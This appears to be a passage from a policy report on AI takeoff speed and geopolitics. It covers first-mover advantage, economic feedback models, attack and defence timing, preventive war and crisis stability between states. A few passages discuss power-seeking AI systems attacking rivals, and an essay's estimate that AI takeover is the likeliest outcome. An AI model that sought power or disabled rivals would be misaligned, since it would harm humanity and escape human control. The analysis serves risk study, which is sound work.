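But the industrial powers were near-equals only with each other. A handful of them divided up most of the world, and Kokotajlo thinks that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted. A repeat of the Industrial Revolution would therefore leave several AI powers only if at least two states had the chips, money and skills to keep up. Everyone else could end up unable to resist those states.

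The comparison also depends on whether theft and imitation speed up as much as technological progress does. If a technology once took 30 years to spread, keeping countries as equal as before would require it to spread in three years if progress became 10 times faster, and in less than four months if progress became 100 times faster. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little faster, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

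An AI company can also keep its technology secret more easily than a national economy can, because thousands of people in an economy use a new machine every day. But a thief who copies a finished AI model can run it almost immediately, given enough chips, and nobody could steal a finished steel industry that way. So AI may leak less often than industrial technology did, but each leak could matter much more.

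Coalitions may also be harder to form. Countries could once punish a hoarder by refusing to trade with it. Kokotajlo thinks pooling AI research would be harder than organising an embargo, because research depends more on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition is in effect one more project and might itself become dominant. For relations between states, though, a coalition of several governments is very different from one government ruling the rest, at least while its members can still leave.

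### A lead of months in a fast-moving world

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan but argued that it still left at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world. He guessed that if military strength were rated like chess skill, the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, a gap at which the stronger chess player wins about 90 percent of the time. He said he was no historian, but thought that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then.

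Critics told him that a project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project can publish its discoveries or keep them private, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the most private discoveries then has access to more ideas than any other, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more ideas helps a project discover new ones faster, its advantage grows. It wouldn't have to sell its technology to survive, because investors, parent companies or governments could support it for years. He pointed out that DeepMind was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

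In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff but keep using public research. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. His conversion actually gives 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year benchmark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

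A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If each project produces its own progress, the projects are like two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the follower stays three seconds behind. If most progress instead comes from outside and reaches both projects, it is like a strong wind that provides 90 percent of both cars' acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the follower covers it in much less than three seconds.

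Suppose, for example, that every project gains 100 ideas a year before the takeoff, and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own secrets, while the follower gains only the 900 public ones. At that rate, a gap of 300 ideas is a lead of only four months. After three years of the leader keeping its secrets, the gap is 600 ideas, or eight months. But the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo considered decisive would be 3,000 ideas at the pre-takeoff rate.

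Faster progress shortens both the lead needed for domination and the leader's actual lead. The leader gains a net advantage only by accumulating secrets, which takes time. The table shows how long the leader would need to go from 300 secret ideas to 3,000 if nothing leaked and the follower made no private discoveries.

| Share of its progress the leader keeps secret | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
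|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 percent | 9 years | 11 months |

Leaks change the slower column most. If rivals learn a fifth of the leader's secrets every year, the leader can never hold more than five years' worth of private discoveries. At ten times the old pace, that limit is 500 or 1,500 ideas, depending on the share, so the leader never reaches 3,000. At 100 times the old pace, the limit is 5,000 or 15,000. Kokotajlo's original conclusion can therefore still hold despite his mistake, but only if progress speeds up far more than leaks do.

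He himself concluded that the argument was wrong. He saw a strong automatic tendency against domination in any takeoff spread across many projects. He still believed that a project could dominate if it kept a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He also thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. Such a company might not need to fight, since it could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism.

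Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as conceding that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubted only that smaller actors such as companies could do it. His argument that a slow takeoff leaves several powers is therefore much stronger for companies within a country than for countries, which can control chip exports, fund research on a huge scale and forbid publication.

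### When an economic lead feeds itself

A leader can also use its present strength to gain more strength later. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models when this effect outweighs the forces that help a follower catch up. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which a lead reinforces itself until no policy the follower adopts can restore the balance. He does not claim that the leader could use this advantage to coerce anyone.

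His model has two blocs of countries and tracks four gaps between them:

- T, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- U, the deployment gap, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- H, the hardware gap, is how much more computing capacity it has to run that AI.
- K, the capital gap, is how much more of everything else it has, such as factories and equipment.

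Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + U). If the leader lacks the hardware to use AI as widely as it wants, H replaces U.

The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen its lead in technology, deployment and hardware. Once these have faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

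Change in T = tT + β × (the smaller of U and H)

Change in U = uU + ρT − τ × (the amount by which U exceeds H, if it does)

Change in H = hH + μY

The letters t, u and h show how each gap changes when left alone. A negative value means that the gap closes, as rivals copy technology, adopt AI themselves or build their own data centres. At −0.14, half of a gap disappears in five years. Sytsma always makes u and h negative, but he allows t to be positive to represent an intelligence explosion, in which better AI helps its owner build still better AI.

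The other letters represent how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Ordinary capital either adjusts immediately to the leader's higher productivity or catches up gradually.

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when two conditions hold:

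t + u < 0 and tu > βρ

The second condition compares how quickly the follower catches up (tu) with how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other (βρ). In one of Sytsma's examples, t and u are both −0.2, so tu is 0.04, while β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81. Because βρ is larger, the gaps grow even though the follower is copying quickly. He calls this a development flywheel.

If hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for the gaps to close is instead:

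t(h + μ) > βμ

Another of his examples shows how much scarce hardware can matter. With t, u and h all at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05, βρ (0.08) exceeds tu (0.0225), so the leader would pull away if it had plenty of hardware. With scarce hardware, the left side of the new condition is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the gaps close. But if the leader puts more of its extra income into hardware, raising μ to 0.07, the two sides become 0.012 and 0.014, and the gaps grow again despite the shortage.

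### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The conditions favoured convergence in about 21 percent of the simulations. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was growing but had not reached that level.

In those 28 percent of runs, the leader's advantage was much smaller than the name "decisive economic advantage" suggests. After 20 years, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Rivals that close in income could easily still be near-peer powers.

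The length of the head start matters less than one might expect. The table shows the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

| Head start | Capital adjusts quickly | Capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Making the head start eight times as long raises the share by 16 to 20 percentage points but hardly changes the share of runs that converge. The outcome depends more on whether the feedbacks are strong enough to widen the gap than on how far ahead the leader begins.

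Sytsma's main finding is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. An explosion is sufficient because, within his ranges, any positive value of t makes the gaps grow. But 82 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap had no intelligence explosion. In 80 of these, the leader kept turning higher income into more hardware, and in the other two the development flywheel was enough.

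But the 51 percent figure shouldn't be read as a probability, because it depends on how many runs assume an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew t evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gives about five runs in eight an intelligence explosion. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had only a 20 percent chance, and kept everything else the same, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time. In the simulations, dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible but rare.

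Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, and it took longer without one, so the follower would have time to respond. Sytsma tested a medium-strength campaign to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research, starting once the leader was five times as rich. The campaign prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of the cases with one. Acting earlier generally worked better. However, a follower so much poorer than the leader might struggle to organise such a campaign, and the leader might treat it as a hostile act.

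Several of Sytsma's assumptions favour the leader. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which removes a bottleneck that would otherwise slow the leader, although he finds that a decisive advantage is still possible without this assumption. He also assumes that the strength of each feedback stays constant. If followers copied faster as they fell further behind, he notes, a gap that grows without limit in his model would settle at some very large but finite size. He leaves out alliances, which are central to the argument that several powers would survive, and assumes that people can control the AI they deploy.

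### The time needed to attack

Income alone doesn't eliminate a rival. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead ask whether the leader can disable the follower before the follower can defend itself. They write about AI systems that seek power for themselves, and they think humanity would probably be safer with several such systems than with one. Their model can also describe governments.

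It has four lengths of time. Takeoff time is how long an AI needs to become capable of planning an attack or a defence. Lag time is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff. Attack time and defence time are how long each side then needs to prepare. A successful attack disables an undefended rival permanently, and a completed defence stops any attack. The leader can strike after

takeoff time + attack time,

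and the follower is safe after

lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out. One power remains if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time, and otherwise both survive. If this is right, takeoff speed has no direct effect on the number of powers, so a ten-year takeoff could end the same way as a ten-day one.

The probabilities come from treating each length of time as uncertain. If rivals' lag behind the leader averages 60 days, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, a single power is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, with defence still at 3, the chance of a single power is about 0.3 percent. Lengthening that lag to 35 days, with the same uncertainty, would raise the chance to about 97 percent, so a few extra weeks of lead can decide the outcome when an attack takes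 weeks to prepare.

More rivals make a single winner less likely. The leader has to defeat every one of them in time while dividing its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 59 percent of the time. An AI that didn't know whether it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself, since a rival might already be preparing to strike.

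Takeoff speed can still matter indirectly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that every AI has the same takeoff time and that relative strength doesn't affect who wins. They acknowledge that if relative strength did affect who wins, the shape of the takeoff would matter again. Bostrom gives the example of a year-long takeoff with nine slow months followed by three very fast ones, in which the follower is six months behind. The leader becomes superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the fast stage. If the leader could use those three months to prepare an attack that the follower couldn't stop, it would win because of how progress accelerated.

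For a state, attack time includes the fielding lag, which is the time it takes to turn better AI into usable military force. Suppose the follower is a year behind and needs another year to build a defence. If the leader needs three years to build its new weapons, both survive. If the leader can disable the follower's forces with a cyberattack prepared in a week, only the leader survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also leave out bargaining, because they expect the commitment problems that Fearon described to prevent any deal. The leader in their model therefore attacks unless failure would do it too much harm, but a government that could win might still prefer not to fight.

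### Four combinations of speed and number

Fast and slow takeoffs can each end with one power or several.

| Takeoff | Powers left | What produces this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | The leader starts well before its rivals compared with the length of the takeoff, keeps its methods secret, and can attack before they have a defence. |
| Fast | Several | Rivals start almost together, or one steals the other's model and has enough chips to run it. Several also survive if preparing an attack takes longer than the lead plus the time needed to build a defence. |
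| Slow | One | One power builds on its own gains faster than rivals can copy them, because its AI improves itself or because its income pays for ever more hardware. Keeping a large share of the world's research secret for long enough has the same effect. |
| Slow | Several | Most progress is public or leaks quickly, at least two powers have the hardware to use it, and followers join forces or build defences before the leader can defeat them. |

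## The view that a fast takeoff is more dangerous because a brief lead invites attack

A fast takeoff can put one power far ahead of its rivals for only a few months, as in the earlier example of two projects six months apart. Some writers think this brief lead makes a fast takeoff more dangerous than a slow one because it gives both sides a reason to attack. The leader may want to disarm its rivals or force terms on them before its advantage expires, and the rivals may want to attack before that advantage becomes decisive.

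The leader attacks because it expects its lead to shrink, while the followers attack because they expect that lead to grow.

### Why a leader might disarm its rivals

In the bargaining model from the first section, a state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall, and at the peak of a temporary lead that state is the leader. In the example used there, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 5.6 percentage points over the next year. If the leader instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, and war would cost it 10 percent of the prize rather than 20, it attacks if it expects a fall of more than about 1.7 points, because a state that could take nearly everything by force gains little from any concession its rival can make.

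The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that great powers soon copy each other's weapons, so a lead in AI brings only temporary rewards. For a lasting victory, a country would have to conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent subordination. They call such a surprise attack a moral abomination and use the point to argue against racing. But a government that had already raced and won a lead might conclude from the same facts that it should attack before the lead disappeared.

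A shorter lead makes an attack more urgent for the leader but also harder to complete in time. A government with a twenty-year lead can wait to see whether its rival becomes hostile, and its successors can still attack if the rival does. If the lead will last only six months, the government would have to build its new weapons, decide to use them and carry out the attack before the lead ends.

The leader also has to judge whether an attack would succeed. Mateusz points out in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The 1991 Gulf War went much better, but the coalition only had to drive an army out of Kuwait. Keeping a large country out of AI permanently would be more like the attempts to change governments.

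Even a state that was certain to win might not attack, because its own losses could be too great. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves almost no chance of failure, from an overwhelming one, which also lets the attacker win with almost no losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose a few cities to nuclear weapons that survived its attack. It would also divert resources from its own economic boom and lose the gains from trading with the country it attacked.

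A leader can let its lead expire if it expects a rival to catch up and then live alongside it, as the Soviet Union did with the United States, but it has much more to fear from waiting if it expects the rival to overtake and dominate it. Mateusz adds that even the side more likely to win the race might attack to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. A government with a 90 percent chance of staying ahead might still think a 10 percent chance of falling behind is too high if attacking looked safe.

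The leader might also be able to stop its rival without fighting, by demanding inspections of the rival's data centres, cutting off its supplies or paying it to stop. Effective inspections would remove the leader's reason to hurry, because the rival could no longer catch up in secret. Economic pressure usually takes years to work, so it is a poor substitute for force when the lead lasts months. Paying the rival could be cheap. If the two economies start at the same size and the leader's becomes ten times as large, the leader could double the rival's original income by giving up a tenth of its own. But most of the money would arrive after the rival had abandoned its AI programme, when it could no longer make the leader pay.

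### Why followers might attack first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence is also a case for attacking whoever is ahead. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival. The paper doesn't defend these assumptions, but argues that if they are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, especially if it might let the United States neutralise their nuclear forces. They would then have as strong a reason to stop the project as the United States had to start it.

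Katzke and Futerman argue that attacking a nuclear-armed leader could still seem less dangerous to a follower than the outcome it was meant to prevent, because nuclear retaliation would be a risk rather than a certainty. The follower might hope to keep the war limited, and it would only need to do enough damage to erase the lead. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

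They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt that any would work:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- It might hide its progress. But rivals can watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning to let the race continue. But the race would then have to be so close that the leader could spare no time for safety.

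If rivals can steal the leader's work by spying, they can keep up and the leader gains little by racing, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be decisive. A government can sensibly race on much weaker evidence of this than it would need to start a war. Suppose it counts either domination by a rival or a nuclear war as a loss of 100, and racing as a loss of 5. Racing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of domination by more than 5 percentage points, but an attack with a 30 percent risk of nuclear war would have to lower that chance by more than 30 points. A government that thought decisive superintelligence was merely possible could therefore race and reasonably expect its rivals not to attack.

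Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see reasons to doubt that a brief lead would invite attack. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they might be unable to eliminate a rival's programme even if they tried. The authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again to avoid falling under a rival's power, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

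### Whether the danger of attack should stop the race

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might race despite the dangers. Suppose the United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad, it should race, since 10 percent is less than 20. But if racing also carries more than about an 11 percent chance of an attack leading to a war it considers just as bad, holding back is safer.

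They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. Their example payoffs fit this definition if mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing is worth 1 to each, and a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. That threshold is low mainly because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need at least an even chance that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would prefer to race whatever its rival did. A government that thought it could win without provoking an attack might well put the value that high.

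### When the leader's advantage only grows

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues model what governments would do if AI automated most AI research and no international agreement prevented dangerous development. They assume that a country's strength would then depend overwhelmingly on how good its best AI was at improving AI, so the leader's advantage could only grow. The superpowers would therefore race until one of them dominated the world, humans lost control of AI, or a country that was behind started a war.

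If AI progress is easy to predict, or if the leader fails to hide its programme, followers eventually realise that they are going to lose and that they have one last chance to prevent it. Amadori and colleagues expect them to attack at that point. Secrecy and unpredictability would make an attack less likely, but only by keeping followers unaware that they were about to lose.

The leader in this model has no reason to attack early. It gets stronger every month, so it can wait until its rivals are unable to resist. This is a reason to doubt that a powerful leader would hurry to disarm everyone else, but it applies only if the leader is confident that its lead will keep growing. A leader that expected its own research to slow down first would have to consider attacking before that happened.

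Amadori and colleagues think middle powers, meaning countries too weak to compete with the superpowers in AI, would have little control over any of this. Some of them have nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to specify which AI development would lead them to use those weapons, and a nuclear threat leaves few smaller steps to take before carrying it out. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to replace those supplies within a handful of years. In a takeoff of less than a year, the replacements would come too late to help the leader, though it could still run the chips it already had.

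A middle power might instead side with one superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". That superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forced it to. If it had an even chance of coming first and an 80 percent chance of managing each of the other steps, the strategy would succeed only about a quarter of the time. Their follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers join together under a binding agreement instead.

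If AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, Amadori and colleagues find the future harder to predict, because strength would again depend on many things besides AI.

### How fear on one side increases fear on the other

The table shows who has a reason to attack if both sides correctly predict what will happen to the lead.

| What happens to the lead | Leader's reason to attack | Followers' reason to attack |
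|---|---|---|
| It grows until rivals can't resist | Weak, because waiting makes the leader stronger | Strong while an attack could still succeed |
| It grows for some months and then shrinks | Strong near the peak | Strong before the peak |
| It stays small | Weak, because the leader couldn't disarm anyone | Weak, because waiting makes the followers no worse off |

The middle row is the most dangerous because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a follower thinks that attacking now would give it a 60 percent chance of remaining independent. If it waits, it expects to remain independent unless the leader disarms it at the peak, so it will wait as long as it puts the chance of that below 40 percent. At first it estimates 25 percent and only prepares an attack in case things get worse. The leader sees these preparations and starts planning to disarm the follower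 before it can strike. When the follower discovers the plan, it raises its estimate to 50 percent and attacks. Its motive was preventive at first and became pre-emptive, though neither government wanted a war at the start.

Even gentler measures can have this effect. A leader that demands inspections may sincerely want an alternative to war, but its rival could see the inspections as a way to find targets.

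Disagreement about the future can be dangerous because each side may believe that waiting will weaken its position. This happens when the leader thinks its followers are about to catch up and the followers think the leader is about to pull too far ahead to catch. Better information would correct at least one of these beliefs, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent war, because it might confirm the fears of whichever side was right.

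In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine how certainty affects two states that must choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The state with more computing power and better research is more likely to win. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both states, and pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. When the states are confident that superintelligence is possible and don't fear catastrophe enough, the leader becomes self-confident and the follower desperate, so both race. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under more conditions, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

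They call the outcome in which both states race "Preemption", but neither state can attack the other in their model. The result still suggests that uncertainty might restrain a leader considering an attack, since a government that doubts its new weapons would work has good reason not to test them on a nuclear power. Uncertainty can also make followers more willing to wait, because the leader's project might fail on its own. Uncertainty is less reassuring in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming attack could make states quick to fire even if the fear were unjustified.

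### Several powers holding a decisive advantage in turn

If one power gains a decisive advantage and doesn't use it, another might gain one later. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that this couldn't happen many times, because it is implausible that several groups would each hold such an advantage and none would use it to entrench its influence. For example, if each holder had a 70 percent chance of restraint, three in a row would hold back only about a third of the time. The first holder could do the same calculation and decide that its own restraint would only pass the choice to someone it trusted less.

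But if a follower catches up with the leader and both continue at the same speed, neither has a decisive advantage. To gain one, the follower must overtake the leader by a wide margin, perhaps by finding a better method or by stealing the leader's AI and taking fewer precautions with it. A leader that thought this unlikely could let its lead expire, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes that monopoly as a chance to dominate the world.

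A state could also use its advantage without conquering others. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the first state with superintelligence chooses to give up its power and give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. In another, rivals discover a secret project before it succeeds and threaten its government until it agrees to a joint one. In a third, the government offers token concessions after rivals discover its project. The rivals accept because they underestimate the danger, and the project continues in secret until it succeeds. The essay compares this delay to the response to the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. Foreign governments took two years to carry out inspections after a defector revealed that programme, and an AI project might need only a few months.

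The essay puts the chance that the leading project will try to dominate at two in three, and the chance that such an attempt will avoid existential catastrophe, meaning AI destroying or disempowering humanity, at one in four. It gives cooperative attempts a one in three chance of happening and a three in four chance of avoiding catastrophe. Together, these guesses by one person imply about a 17 percent chance of domination by one country, a 25 percent chance of a lasting balance between several, and a 58 percent chance of existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that the essay seemed to assume AI would give a state a decisive advantage before it endangered everyone. The author replied that an AI takeover was the most likely outcome. If so, the argument about successive holders mostly concerns the minority of futures in which humans stay in control.

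### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A leader that didn't intend to attack could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The commitment problem described earlier is unusually severe here, because a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need trade, allies or a good reputation. The penalties that normally make governments keep their word could then matter little to it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

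They add the problem of type shift, a change in a government's intentions. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. A rival could believe the current president and still attack because it fears the next one.

Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve either problem. In ordinary crises, a state can show that it is serious by spending more than a bluffing state would. But a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful state does. It will spend as much as the peaceful state, wait until it is strong enough and then break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore prefer costs that the leader would recover only by keeping its word, though these would have to outweigh the value of dominating the world.

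They are more optimistic if the rival is uncertain. The rival is in danger only if three things are true: a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is about to get one, and the United States wants to use it. If the rival gives each of these a 60 percent chance, it sees a 22 percent chance of disaster. A promise that halves its estimate of the third would reduce this to 11 percent, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same promise would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60 percent to 30 percent.

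Patell and Guest also think restraint is easier to promise if the lead is temporary, because the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. The rival may find such a promise easier to believe, but a temporary lead also gives the leader a reason to attack, which can make breaking the promise more tempting.

### When a takeoff is too fast to stop

Followers can attack a leader only if they notice what is happening in time. Delaney, who treats the United States as the leader and China as the follower, thinks China might miss a very fast takeoff. If takeoff is too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. In a takeoff lasting months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that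 it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. Together these imply a 42 percent chance that both happen, though much of that probability could be for cyberattacks or covert sabotage rather than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and expect threats of such sabotage to become a standing form of deterrence.

If Delaney is right, the risk of attack doesn't rise steadily with speed. A two-week takeoff might leave one power dominant before any other government had decided what to do, while a nine-month takeoff would give a rival several months to act. The most dangerous range also includes some takeoffs that this report counts as slow. Katzke and Futerman note that if a leader pulled away gradually, the losing states would see the result coming and could intervene long before the lead became decisive. They still think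 a slow takeoff is less likely to produce such a lead, because other countries would adopt the technology along the way.

A takeoff too fast to interrupt could still give a government reason to attack, because a government that expected one could attack before it started. That government would have to risk a nuclear war based on a forecast, while its rival's AI programme still looked like ordinary business.

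## The view that a fast takeoff leaves too little time to decide

The governments described so far attack because they expect to be weaker later. Other writers worry about governments that would much rather not fight but have to act before they can find out what their rivals are doing. A faster takeoff would give them less time to find out.

Their worry is about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how it can fail through what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder is about to. The householder can see this, so he has a reason to shoot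 first, which gives the burglar another reason to shoot.

### A game of waiting and striking

Suppose two governments in a crisis each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each choice is worth to the government making it.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 6 | 2 |

If q is the chance that the other side strikes, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) on average and striking is worth 6(1 − q) + 2q. Waiting is better as long as q is below two thirds, so even quite suspicious governments stay at peace. If new weapons make a surprise attack more effective, the payoff from striking alone might rise from 6 to 9. Both governments would still prefer peace, but each would strike if it thought the chance of an attack was above one third. If the payoff rises above 10, striking is better whatever the other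 side does, so even a government that trusts the other to wait has reason to strike.

Protecting a government's forces has the opposite effect. If enough weapons survive for the government to retaliate, being struck is worth 2 instead of 0, and waiting is better at any q below 1, even when striking alone is worth 9.

Fear can also feed on itself when governments don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose each believes its rival could be any of these:

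| Rival's payoff from striking alone | Chance | Rival waits if it puts the chance of attack below |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | never waits |
| 9.6 | 20% | 17% |
| 9 | 20% | 33% |
| 8 | 40% | 50% |

A government with a payoff of 11 always strikes. The 20 percent chance of facing one is too high for a government with a payoff of 9.6, so it strikes too. The chance of attack is now 40 percent, which is too high for a government with a payoff of 9. When that government also strikes, the chance rises to 60 percent, and the last group strikes as well. Every government strikes, although four in five would have preferred peace. If the chance of a rival with a payoff of 11 had been 15 percent, none of the others would have struck.

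Leaders could go through this reasoning in an afternoon. It takes much longer to find out which kind of rival they actually face.

### Months to judge a rival

Time pressure can be strategic or operational. A government under strategic time pressure has only months to judge a rival's AI programme and decide what to do about it. Operational time pressure arises once a military crisis has begun and leaders have minutes or hours to decide.

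In a fast takeoff, intelligence about a rival's AI goes out of date quickly. At the tenfold speed-up described earlier, a three-month-old estimate is two and a half ordinary years of progress behind. Agencies would have little chance to check one source against another before the rival replaced the system they were studying. Allies also need time to reach their own view before they agree to sanctions or let anyone use their bases. A government that can't wait for them has fewer alternatives to acting alone.

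Diplomacy is slower still. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on nuclear strategy, talks between armed forces and confidence-building measures. The superpowers set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed that they needed one.

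Governments would also have less time to learn what new weapons do. Armies usually learn this from tests, exercises and other countries' wars. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) adds in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that a state with a new military advantage may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without letting its rivals study it and respond. Japan faced the same problem with Russia before the war of 1904.

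### Minutes in a crisis

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many of his advisers at first favoured air strikes. They discussed the options in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade instead. Neither he nor his advisers knew that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had been forced to decide within an hour, he might well have chosen the air strikes.

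A crisis that lasts an hour leaves almost no time to call allies or send an envoy, but the main loss may be the chance to check the evidence again. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rival is about to strike. A warning system always sounds when an attack is coming, but also sounds 1 percent of the time when none is. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 50 percent. At those odds, in the game above, a government with a payoff of 6 from striking alone would still wait, but one with a payoff of 9 would strike. A second, independent check that was equally accurate would clear 99 out of 100 false alarms.

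People can also be too slow to correct a mistake. When the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in 2024, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

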